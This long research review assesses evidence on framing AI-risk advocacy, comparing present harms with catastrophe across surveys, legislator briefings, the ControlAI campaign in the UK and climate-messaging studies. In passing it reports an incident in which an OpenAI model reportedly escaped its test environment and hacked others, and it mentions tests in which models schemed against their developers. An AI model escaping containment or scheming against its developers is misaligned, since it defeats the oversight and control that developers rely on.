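A warning about jobs therefore raised general demand for action, though not by a huge amount. Politicians could learn less from its effects about which policies to adopt. When participants chose a preferred policy, all three statements slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. Even the optimistic statement had this effect, so part of it may have come from simply reading about the subject. The clearest difference was over a tax on robots, which was more popular among people who had read the pessimistic statement than among those who had read the optimistic one.

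Participants could also choose one of three petitions and follow a link to sign it on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did. Readers should keep this gap in mind when interpreting any ranking based on what people say they would do, including best-worst scores and a willingness index.

People who read the balanced statement were more likely to want intervention, but reading either that statement or the optimistic one made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI changes which policies people want while making them less likely to mobilize. They suggest this may help explain why politicians have been reluctant to campaign on AI. Their data are from 2024, before AI became a prominent election issue in the United States, so the explanation may be out of date there.

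Focus groups described by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest another reason why concern about jobs may not lead to action. People cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics, and many saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message about jobs may need to explain why the problem calls for a law before it can win support for one.

The same problem affects comparisons of real campaigns. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts a London protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, with a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town. The protest, PauseAI's largest, drew about 300 people in February 2026. The petition gathered more than 1,800 signatures, and the project ended soon after. The post treats this contrast as the ranking "written in behaviour".

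Joining a march takes much more time than giving a signature. The townspeople were also fighting one project near their homes and had an obvious way to win, whereas PauseAI wants governments to restrain a global industry. Either difference could explain the gap in numbers, even if both groups had used the same message.

In Social Change Lab's trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, according to the post. If anger leads people to act, a warning with an identifiable culprit should do better than one that only frightens them. But anger may not have caused the action, since people already inclined to sign petitions about technology companies may also be quicker to get angry at them.

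### Starting with present harm and ending with catastrophe

Advocates can present more than one harm. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious used focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women to test a script that moved from current problems to catastrophic ones. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to show their reaction to each part of the message.

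Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends the following order:

1. Current problems, including jobs, data centers, privacy and harm to children.
2. An emerging problem, namely a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others.
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or seize control, or AI itself threatens humanity.
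4. Specific remedies, such as government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

The second step replaced an earlier attempt to make catastrophe believable. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By the August groups, the details of the incident had become public, so Engagious used an account of what had happened instead. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

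The finding fits the rankings. If warnings about extinction do badly because people can't connect them with anything that has happened, a real event should help. The finding also suggests that warnings about present and future harms need not compete, and that a message about something AI has already done can make a catastrophe easier to believe.

But the evidence for it is thin. Engagious gives no number of participants, names no sponsor, and describes the incident's persuasive effect as "sizable" without giving a figure. Between July and August, Engagious added the incident to its script, but it also added an acknowledgment that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is "dehumanizing". Any of these changes could have improved the reaction, or the August participants could have been easier to convince.

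Engagious could have separated these explanations by randomly assigning some people to hear the August script without the incident, and others to hear catastrophe first and current problems second. Focus group participants also hear one another, so if one person says the incident is terrifying, the others may agree more readily than they would alone. Focus groups can show which words confuse or annoy people and suggest ideas to test, but they can't measure how much a message persuades.

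In the July results, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies may simply have been popular, or the present harms may have been persuasive enough. In either case, an advocate seeking only those policies might gain nothing by including catastrophe, the hardest part of the script.

Conservatives were more willing to accept remedies described as specific measures than as "more regulation." Some liberals liked the specific measures but doubted that companies would obey them or that the government would enforce them competently.

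### Has anyone tested a counted loss?

Most of these experiments compared kinds of harm. The chronic cost frame also requires a figure for a loss that is already happening, and the experiment that comes closest to testing such a figure is about electricity.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. Participants read a positive text about AI's effect on the environment, a negative one, or no text. The negative text warned that putting AI into every Google search would use 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as Ireland. It added that AI's global electricity use could grow by a further 85 to 134 terawatt-hours a year, about as much as the Netherlands or Sweden uses.

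On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text made people's view of AI's environmental impact 29 points more negative than the control group's. It raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points, from an average of about 42. Support rose by 7.6 points when the text cited a scientist and by less when it cited a news article, although the choice of source generally made little difference to people's answers.

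The gap between 29 points and 5 matters to anyone who wants a law, because people can accept that AI uses a lot of electricity and still change their minds only a little about what the government should do. Participants also expected to use AI chatbots less, but their preference for ordinary thermostats over AI-enabled ones did not change significantly.

The text resembles a chronic cost message because its losses are yearly and have a source. But the Ireland figure describes something that had not happened, and the larger figure is a projection. Electricity use is also not itself a harm in the way a stolen pension is. A true chronic cost message would give last year's electricity use and how much it added to people's power bills.

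Brodeur and colleagues did not test a version of the negative text without numbers, so the whole effect could have come from learning that AI uses a lot of electricity. Even with a better figure, they could not have isolated the figure's effect. They also did not test a catastrophe message.

The other tests leave the same gap. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement was a forecast of job losses, not a count of jobs already lost. Trippenbach and colleagues varied the style and theme of their messages and found that statements of risk did better than appeals to consensus or storytelling, but they did not test the same message with and without a yearly loss. Hoes and Gilardi addressed a different question by comparing immediate risks with catastrophic ones.

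There is fairly consistent evidence that many people find some present or everyday harms more compelling than extinction, but no good evidence that putting a number on those harms makes a warning more persuasive. A figure from a known source might convince people who suspect exaggeration. It might also do nothing, or weaken a message that depended on one memorable victim, since people's feelings respond weakly to large totals.

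A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle whether figures make these warnings more persuasive to the public. Researchers would write a message about AI fraud with and without the annual loss, and a message about catastrophe with and without a probability. All four versions would ask for the same law. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. A figure would probably add less than a whole message does, and detecting a difference of 0.1 takes four times as many people. That is about 1,600 per group and 6,300 in total, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

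## What has moved legislators?

Nobody has randomly assigned legislators to hear about AI as a chronic cost or as a catastrophe. The closest experiment tested emails about competition and ethics. The main evidence for the catastrophe frame comes from a British campaign that got 125 parliamentarians to sign a statement mentioning extinction, but the campaign used only that message.

### Stories and fact sheets

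*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a preregistered field experiment on American state legislators. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, the researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices about AI policy and invited them to a webinar. Some offices got a story, others got expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only background on the think tank. The emails stressed either technological competition or AI's ethical implications.

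One of the stories, Schiff and Schiff later explained, was about growing rivalry between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, webinar registrations and attendance. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, and they judged the two equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 5% of the control group had engaged, 6.4% of the expert information group and 6.7% of the story group would have. The competition and ethics versions did equally well, whatever the legislator's party.

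The experiment suggests that a single case can attract as much attention as expert facts, since the Williams story describes a present harm to one victim and gives no figures. Neither version was a chronic cost or catastrophe message, so the experiment doesn't show whether citing an annual loss or telling a story about extinction would attract more attention than either.

A click is also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. Stories can even reduce support for a policy, as Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found when they tested narratives about early childcare on state legislators.

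Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage. Many more states have passed AI laws since, so the same emails might get less engagement today. Well-staffed legislatures also engaged more, which is awkward for advocates because legislatures with fewer staff probably need the information more.

Some evidence suggests that economic talk about AI has an advantage when it comes from voters. An analysis of public and political messages in the United States found that public discussion of AI led federal policymakers to pay more attention to it, but only when the discussion was about economics. The analysis relied on timing, so it is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment.

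### The statement that nobody would sign

ControlAI is a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In late 2024 it began briefing members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. It asked each of them to sign a statement with three parts:

1. Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.
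2. Specialized AI brings benefits, but superintelligent systems would "compromise national and global security".
3. The UK should keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", according to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with parliamentarians, sometimes thought they were right.

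By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement. The total had reached 125 by May 5, including 93 at Westminster. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among the supporters.

The earlier *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) explains how the briefings worked. A campaigner who simply says that AI could cause extinction will be asked "How so?" and has little authority to answer. García Martínez therefore started with the experts' 2023 warning and handed over the list of signatories, which included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The conversation turned to how companies build AI and why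 they might lose control of it only after that.

Some parliamentarians suspected the company heads of exaggerating to attract investors. García Martínez replied that Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same.

The briefings also included present-day evidence. García Martínez described tests in which existing AI models had schemed against their developers, and brought newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often asked to keep. A YouGov poll that ControlAI helped design found that 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

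One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez has since brought up the next step earlier in conversations. This fits research finding that fear appeals work better when people hear that the recommended action will help.

### Did the extinction message win the signatures?

The 125 signatures prove the staffers wrong, because they show that quite a few British politicians will sign a statement about extinction. It is much harder to tell whether mentioning extinction helped, because ControlAI showed everyone the same text. A statement about fraud or jobs, or the same statement without its first sentence, might have won more signatures.

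ControlAI could have run a small experiment by opening half its briefings with extinction and half with present harm, then making the same request in both. With 70 meetings in each group, it would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between signing rates of 36% and 60%, but it would probably have missed a difference of 10 percentage points.

The wording also makes the statement easier to sign than its reputation suggests, because a politician who doubts that AI will kill everyone can still truthfully agree that eminent people have warned about it. Others may have signed out of concern for national security, or because they wanted to hold the government to its promise.

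Signing is also easy for legislators. It requires no public money, no commitment to a particular bill and no vote against their party. The first few signers did risk looking foolish, but the hundredth risked less because 99 colleagues had already signed.

García Martínez reported in May 2025 that one in three of the lawmakers who attended a briefing had signed. A later assessment, co-written by lgonza on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a rate of about 48.5% among politicians who did not support the cause before their meeting. Both rates cover only politicians who agreed to a meeting about AI risk, and those with no interest in the subject could ignore the invitation. According to the assessment, about 9% of all UK parliamentarians had signed.

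Events outside the briefings also helped. García Martínez says the spread of sexualized deepfakes led some parliamentarians to question existing law and want to know more. If so, a present harm helped make them more receptive to a message about extinction.

The figures come largely from ControlAI. Anyone can check the names on its website, but outsiders can't easily check how many meetings it held or who declined to sign. lgonza and the co-author disclose a conflict of interest because they belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff. They also say that ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft.

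They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. The ranking depends heavily on whom one counts. Its 93 Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the two houses, which means about 46 MPs in 16 months. The yearly rates below follow from the assessment's totals for ControlAI and three of the other campaigns:

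| Campaign | Request | All supporters per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Sign a statement on AI | 94 | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | Back a climate and nature bill | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | Back a referendum on the EU | 87 | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Sign a parliamentary motion for a climate law | 118 | 118 |

ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour did, and much more slowly than the other two campaigns. Its lead over Zero Hour comes from peers and members of the devolved legislatures.

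The result is still impressive, because ControlAI had about three full-time staff working on parliamentarians and started without contacts, on an issue that most politicians had barely considered. The climate campaigns asked MPs to act on a problem they already recognized, and the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press. But the campaigns differed in issue, decade, staff and request, so no one can tell from comparing them how much of ControlAI's success came from talking about extinction.

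### Why extinction can come last with the public and still win signatures

Extinction came last in both public rankings of AI harms, and the British ranking measured respondents' willingness to act. These results don't conflict with ControlAI's, for several reasons.

Parliamentarians asked to sign ControlAI's statement only have to accept or decline it, not rank it against other warnings. Someone could care more about jobs than extinction and still sign. If ControlAI had offered five statements and let each parliamentarian sign only one, extinction might have come last in Parliament as well.

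The campaign also needed to persuade only a minority of parliamentarians. Even if nine in ten found extinction the least persuasive AI warning, the remaining tenth could still supply all 125 signatures.

Participants in the public tests read a short message, whereas a parliamentarian could spend 45 minutes asking questions. García Martínez found that many parliamentarians welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions", and some raised objections that would have gone unanswered in a survey. One believed a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. García Martínez suggests asking in reply whether boards always prevent harm.

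Finally, politicians influence one another. García Martínez says the first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get, and growth was then steady up to 40 or 50. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange. Late signers may have responded to a trusted colleague's name as much as to the argument. A survey that asks participants to pick the worst of four messages does not measure this influence.

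### What politicians do with evidence

Legislators also respond to briefings that contain nothing frightening. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) reports an experiment in an unnamed American state legislature, where Zelizer worked for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 real bills and briefed each of 76 legislators one-on-one on four of them, chosen at random. Zelizer could then compare how often each legislator supported those four bills with how often they supported the other twelve.

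Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they heard about and 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). That is a large relative increase from one conversation, and cosponsoring a bill is a more serious commitment than clicking on a link.

One of the bills turned out to contain a serious drafting error. Legislators who had heard about it were 16 points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. A result from one bill is fragile, but it suggests that legislators paid attention to the content rather than just being polite to the person briefing them.

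Zelizer also found that legislators took cues from close colleagues, and that briefings and cues had more effect together than their separate effects would suggest. ControlAI's account of its growth fits this pattern. In later experiments in two state legislatures, a nonpartisan staff member influenced legislators more than a passionate public advocate or professional lobbyists did. Advocates for either frame may therefore gain more by finding someone legislators trust to present their case than by refining it further.

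#### Do politicians want numbers?

The chronic cost frame relies on figures impressing politicians. Cruz (2022) points out in *Informed about whom?* that researchers have extensively studied how single cases and statistics influence ordinary citizens, but have studied their influence on politicians much less.

The best evidence that politicians at least want figures comes from Denmark. A few weeks before the 2021 local elections, researchers emailed more than 6,000 candidates a link to a report on climate change or public schools. Each email said the report covered either statistics, public opinion, media coverage or the positions of political parties. When the email offered statistics, 26.9% of candidates clicked, and when it offered public opinion, 26.5% did. The rate was 3.7 points lower for media coverage and 2.5 points lower for party positions, though the second difference could be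 due to chance. The researchers had expected information about rival parties to attract the most interest.

Candidates were therefore about as interested in numbers as in voters' opinions, which is slight support for the chronic cost frame. But the emails only described the type of information on offer and didn't include any, so the experiment can't show whether a large number would have persuaded them.

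Policymakers who want numbers don't necessarily respond to their size. In *Understanding and increasing policymakers' sensitivity to program impact* (2024), Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell asked officials in US federal agencies to value programs with different effects. The officials' valuations rose with impact, but much less than proportionally. The officials were more sensitive to impact when they saw two programs side by side, or when the researchers converted total costs into an annual cost per person affected.

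An official may react to $2 billion in fraud losses in much the same way as to $20 billion. If so, an advocate should give the official something to compare the figure with, such as the losses from another crime or the loss per household. Toma and Bell studied the benefits of government programs, so applying their findings to AI losses is an inference.

Politicians can also reject figures they dislike. PoliSciData's *Politicians Resist Evidence That Disagrees With Their Beliefs* summarizes randomized survey experiments in which 954 Danish politicians interpreted evidence in line with their existing attitudes. This bias grew when politicians received more contrary evidence, although the researchers had hoped that enough of it would overcome the bias. A legislator who thinks regulation reduces employment may therefore find fault with a fraud estimate even if many sources support it.

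#### Are politicians more rational about risk?

Politicians don't seem to judge risks better than the students and ordinary citizens in most psychological experiments. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with ordinary citizens. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors. Their willingness to take risks depended strongly on whether the researchers described the outcomes as gains or losses. They were also more inclined than the citizens to prefer the status quo and to keep investing in a failing project because of what they had already spent.

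So there is no good reason to expect a legislator to weigh a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster more calmly than a voter would. Attachment to the status quo is a problem for both frames, since both usually come with a request for a new law. It could help an advocate later, once the law exists and opponents want to change it.

### What officials thought before anyone briefed them

Surveys of officials show what beliefs an advocate has to start from, but not which message works. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and a similar number in 2023. Asked about 2025 to 2050, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation, and 48% expected fewer jobs in their community.

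Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, with a larger rise among Republicans than among Democrats. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, and Hatz and colleagues can't separate its influence from everything else that happened that year. An 18-point rise in one year is much larger than the effect of almost any message in the experiments on the public. An advocate who starts a campaign at such a moment could easily credit their message for a change that was already happening.

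Just over half of the local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. García Martínez had the impression that 80% to 85% of the British parliamentarians in the early briefings knew AI mostly from occasional use of a chatbot. Policymakers who know this little about AI may be unusually open to the first clear explanation they hear, whichever frame it uses, but they may be equally open to a later explanation from a company lobbyist.

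Experts also mattered in early American AI legislation. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* combined a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found broad support across parties and concluded that advocates had kept that support partly by recruiting credible academics. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted responded, and those who did may have been more interested in AI than their colleagues. But the finding about academics is another reason to think that much of ControlAI's persuasiveness came from its list of scientists.

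### From signing to legislating

Signing a statement, sponsoring a measure and passing a law are very different achievements. ControlAI's record gets thinner as the commitment grows:

| Step | What happened in Britain |
|---|---|
| Signing a statement | 125 parliamentarians by May 2026 |
| Sponsoring an amendment | One MP with 11 co-sponsors in March 2026 |
| Asking the prime minister to back a ban | More than 70 MPs and peers in September 2026 |
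| Winning government support | The government rejected the ban |

The amendment came from Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement. It would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency, such as a major threat to infrastructure, national security or human life. ControlAI, which advised on the amendment, calls these "kill switch" powers. The co-sponsors included Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

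Sobel later introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. It is a private member's bill, which comes from an individual MP rather than the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

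The letter is better evidence of commitment than the original statement, because it asked for a specific and drastic policy that the government did not want. The number of supporters also suggests that the catastrophe frame can get a sizable group of politicians to do more than express vague concern, though it doesn't show that the frame can persuade a government.

One reason may be that ControlAI concentrated on politicians outside the government, while the AI industry concentrated on ministers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and other pro-AI organizations, and about one with ControlAI. They acknowledge that the comparison is not like-for-like, since ControlAI was mostly trying to meet other people. But ministers control most of Parliament's time, so a hundred signatures from politicians outside the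 government may achieve very little.

In the United States, too, more legislators talk about AI risks than commit to acting on them. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of an AI safety think tank, counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks), but only about three who push for safety even when doing so hurts or isolates them. The second count is partly a judgment call, and the writer's own organization does this kind of advocacy.

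According to the same essay, present harms and familiar dangers did better at a recent G7 meeting. Child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda, and the ministers' declaration mentioned cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but not loss of control. This resembles the American message test, in which children came second and weapons did better than extinction. All seven governments have to agree on a G7 text, which favors the least controversial harms.

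Even so, some American legislators have drafted bills about catastrophic AI. Fortune (2026) reported in July that members of both parties had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligence. Introducing a bill takes more effort than signing a statement, but most bills do not advance after they are introduced.

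Cost often stops legislators from acting. Only six of the 16 bills in Zelizer's experiment reached the floor, although all were meant to help veterans and hardly anyone opposed them. One would have stopped military training courses from counting against students' scholarship limits. Zelizer thinks it probably failed because it would have cost the state $200,000 a year. A credible estimate of yearly losses from AI would at least give legislators a figure to compare with the cost of a new regulator. It is harder to make that comparison for a disaster whose probability nobody agrees on. Nobody has tested whether legislators would use such an estimate this way.

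## What has climate messaging shown about fear, cost and worst cases?

For decades, climate campaigners have had to choose between talking about chronic costs, such as asthma, flood damage and household bills, and talking about catastrophe, such as collapsing ice sheets and an uninhabitable planet. Researchers have tested these messages on far more people than have taken part in experiments about AI. In the largest tests, a single message raised support for climate policy by a few points at most.

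### Frightening messages

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared 11 short messages and exercises in 63 countries. They randomly assigned 59,440 people to one of the 11 or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" text about the consequences of climate change, the closest thing in the study to a catastrophe frame. The best performer was different for each outcome:

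| Outcome | Best performer | Gain over control |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policy (0 to 100) | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share a climate fact online | The doom and gloom text | 12.1% |
| Pages of tedious work done to plant trees (0 to 8) | None | None |

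The doom text was easily the most effective at getting people to share a fact, the outcome that required the least of them. The fact was about how much skipping meat and dairy at two meals a day cuts emissions from food, so people who shared it were not demanding a new law. In the tree-planting task, participants searched through pages of numbers, and each page they finished paid for a real tree. People who had read the doom text finished fewer pages than the control group. Fatigue may explain part of the drop, since the interventions that reduced tree planting were also the longest, but some of the reductions remained after Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time.

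None of the 11 lowered support for climate policy on average, but the doom text lowered it among people whose initial belief in climate change was below about 65 out of 100. Average belief was nearly 86, so these people were a minority, but they are the ones an advocate has to persuade when a bill needs votes from skeptics.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) also examined whether a more alarming message had more effect. Some of its 10,527 participants read that scientists agree humans are causing climate change. Others also read that scientists agree it is a crisis. The first message corrected many people's mistaken ideas about scientific opinion and slightly increased their worry, but it did not directly raise support for public action. Adding the statement about a crisis made no further difference.

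Fear motivated people more when they imagined a disaster that would happen to them and that someone could still prevent. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 interventions on 7,624 American adults. The one that most increased people's intentions to act asked them to imagine themselves in a bad future caused by a failure to deal with climate change. It also made them more afraid and angrier. Neither imagining a good future nor seeing an estimate of their own carbon footprint reliably increased people's intentions, although the footprint estimate did convince them that their actions mattered. These results show only what people intended to do, and in the AI petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues, most people who said they would sign never did.

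A vivid story can also make success seem less likely. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents two versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Some parents read a factual report, while others read AI-written letters from a stranger living in 2050 or from their own grown child. The letters made parents feel more for people in 2050 but changed neither their support for climate policy nor their donations. Parents who read the letters also rated the good future as less likely than those who read the report, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The comparison is somewhat shaky because the analysis excluded anyone who had not opened both scenarios, leaving 659 people in the report group and only 480 in the group with letters from their own child.

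Some people may reject a warning because they dislike the remedy. Reactance is psychologists' term for the urge to resist pressure that seems to threaten one's freedom. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) describes the problem in Switzerland, where 81% of residents said they would pay more for local and seasonal products but only 40% were willing to give up their car.

Skeptics do not always respond badly to fear, though. *More than scientists* (2025) cites Hine and colleagues' study of 60 real messages about preparing for climate impacts. Strongly negative messages increased the intention to prepare even among people who dismissed climate change. Messages that discussed local damage without mentioning climate change worked particularly well with this group. Preparing for a flood protects the person who does it, whatever caused the flood, so these results may not extend to support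 for laws that cut emissions.

### Health and household costs

Most experiments on the continuing harms of climate change are about health. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* (Chan, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 studies with 183,486 participants. Health messages won more support for environmental policy than messages about jobs, investment and markets in all four studies that compared them. They did better than messages about nature in six studies and no differently in four.

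This is decent evidence for messages about present harms, though not necessarily for messages that count those harms. The economic messages did worse, which is a reason to be cautious about leading with a dollar figure.

Health messages were much less successful at getting people to act. Four randomized experiments recorded whether participants took a step such as clicking on a petition link. Two found no effect, and in the other two, people who read a health message were less likely to act than people who read a standard climate message. One experiment in the review tested the messages on 335 members of the Canadian Parliament. A health message was no better than an environmental one at getting them to post about climate on Twitter.

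Chan and colleagues also found one study that presented the same facts about biodiversity loss and health in more and less catastrophic language. Readers of the more catastrophic version thought the threat was smaller than the other readers did. This is a single result from a literature with weak reporting, where only 8 of the 44 randomized trials met at least three of the five quality criteria.

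An influential earlier experiment found that the choice of frame hardly mattered. In *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) gave 1,664 Americans different reasons to cut emissions. Some read about reducing climate risks, others about green jobs and innovation, stronger communities or better health. None of the alternatives reliably increased support for policy or willingness to act, even among skeptics. Bernauer and McGrath advised policymakers to keep climate risk as the main justification, since switching would take time and attention for no clear gain.

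The study's sample was too small to rule out modest effects, because detecting those would take about as many people in each group as the study had in total. Its economic message also differed from a chronic cost message, because it promised benefits from climate policy rather than describing losses from doing nothing.

Newer experiments are large enough to detect small effects. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six improved several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations. According to ScienceUpFirst's summary, the most successful message stressed the scientific consensus and prepared readers for attempts to cast doubt on it. An appeal to protect the purity of American land also did well.

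The effects varied little between Democrats and Republicans. This seems to conflict with the doom text's effect on skeptics, but party is not the same as belief in climate change, and the two studies used different messages. The review *Political enablers of ambitious climate policies* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive on whether framing can overcome political divisions.

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 interventions on an even larger sample of 31,324 Americans. One asked people whether climate change was raising the price of energy, food and healthcare, and corrected their mistakes. Another described climate change as the biggest global health threat of the century. But the most consistently effective intervention described campaigns that had succeeded and told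 people that taking part would make them happier. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. Advocacy included writing a letter to a representative, which the researchers delivered.

Adding an example of a law that worked might therefore help an advocate more than choosing between a cost figure and a catastrophe. Research on fear appeals also suggests this.

### Weitzman, Nordhaus and the hidden tail

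Economists have argued over whether an average yearly damage figure can describe the danger of climate change. In 2009 Martin Weitzman of Harvard argued that it may leave out what matters most. William Nordhaus of Yale, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate economics, thought Weitzman had overstated the problem.

Weitzman began with climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. From the studies available at the time, he put the chance of more than 7°C of warming at about 5% and of more than 10°C at about 1%. Scientists estimate the spread of possible values from limited data, and uncertainty about that spread makes extreme values more likely than they would be under a bell curve. The probabilities then shrink slowly as the outcomes get worse, which statisticians call a fat tail.

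A small example shows why the speed matters. Suppose at most one of five losses can happen in any year, and the smallest has a 50% chance. Each tenfold increase in size makes a loss 100 times less likely with the thin tail below, but only five times less likely with the fat tail.

| Size of loss | Chance per year, thin tail | Expected loss, thin tail | Chance per year, fat tail | Expected loss, fat tail |
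|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% | $500 million | 50% | $0.5 billion |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | $50 million | 10% | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | 0.005% | $5 million | 2% | $2 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0.00005% | $500,000 | 0.4% | $4 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.0000005% | $50,000 | 0.08% | $8 billion |
| Total | | $556 million | | $15.5 billion |

With the thin tail, the smallest loss makes up 90% of the total, so ignoring the disasters would change the estimate little. With the fat tail, the two largest losses make up 77% of the total, but there is a 91% chance that neither will happen in a given 20 years. Average losses over 20 years without either would be about $3.5 billion a year, less than a quarter of the true expected loss. An advocate who quoted that figure as "the annual cost" would report the record accurately but omit most of the risk.

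The fat-tailed total also depends on where the table stops. A sixth row, for a $100 trillion loss with a 0.016% chance, would add $16 billion and roughly double the total. Each further row would add twice as much as the one before, because the losses grow tenfold while their probabilities shrink fivefold.

Real losses can't grow forever, since people can't lose more than they have. But Weitzman also considered how much each loss hurts. Losing $1,000 is worse for a poor person than for a rich one, and in a formula economists commonly use, the harm from each further loss grows without limit as people approach having nothing. When Weitzman combined this formula with a fat tail, the expected harm became infinite. This result, which he called the dismal theorem, implies that society should be willing to give up almost anything today to make the future slightly safer.

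Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He argued that, in practice, the result of a cost-benefit calculation may depend mostly on what the analyst assumes about the very worst cases, for which there is the least evidence.

Nordhaus made three main objections:

1. The theorem holds only under special conditions. If the probabilities shrink fast enough, or if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, the expected harm is finite.
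2. The theorem proves too much. By the same reasoning, society should spend nearly all its income to remove a minuscule chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity.
3. Governments can respond. When Nordhaus put extreme assumptions into his own climate-economy model, disaster followed only if the climate was very sensitive, damage rose very steeply with temperature *and* governments did nothing.

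Weitzman answered the last objection by pointing out that the climate responds slowly and carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so by the time the danger is obvious, it may be too late to avoid it.

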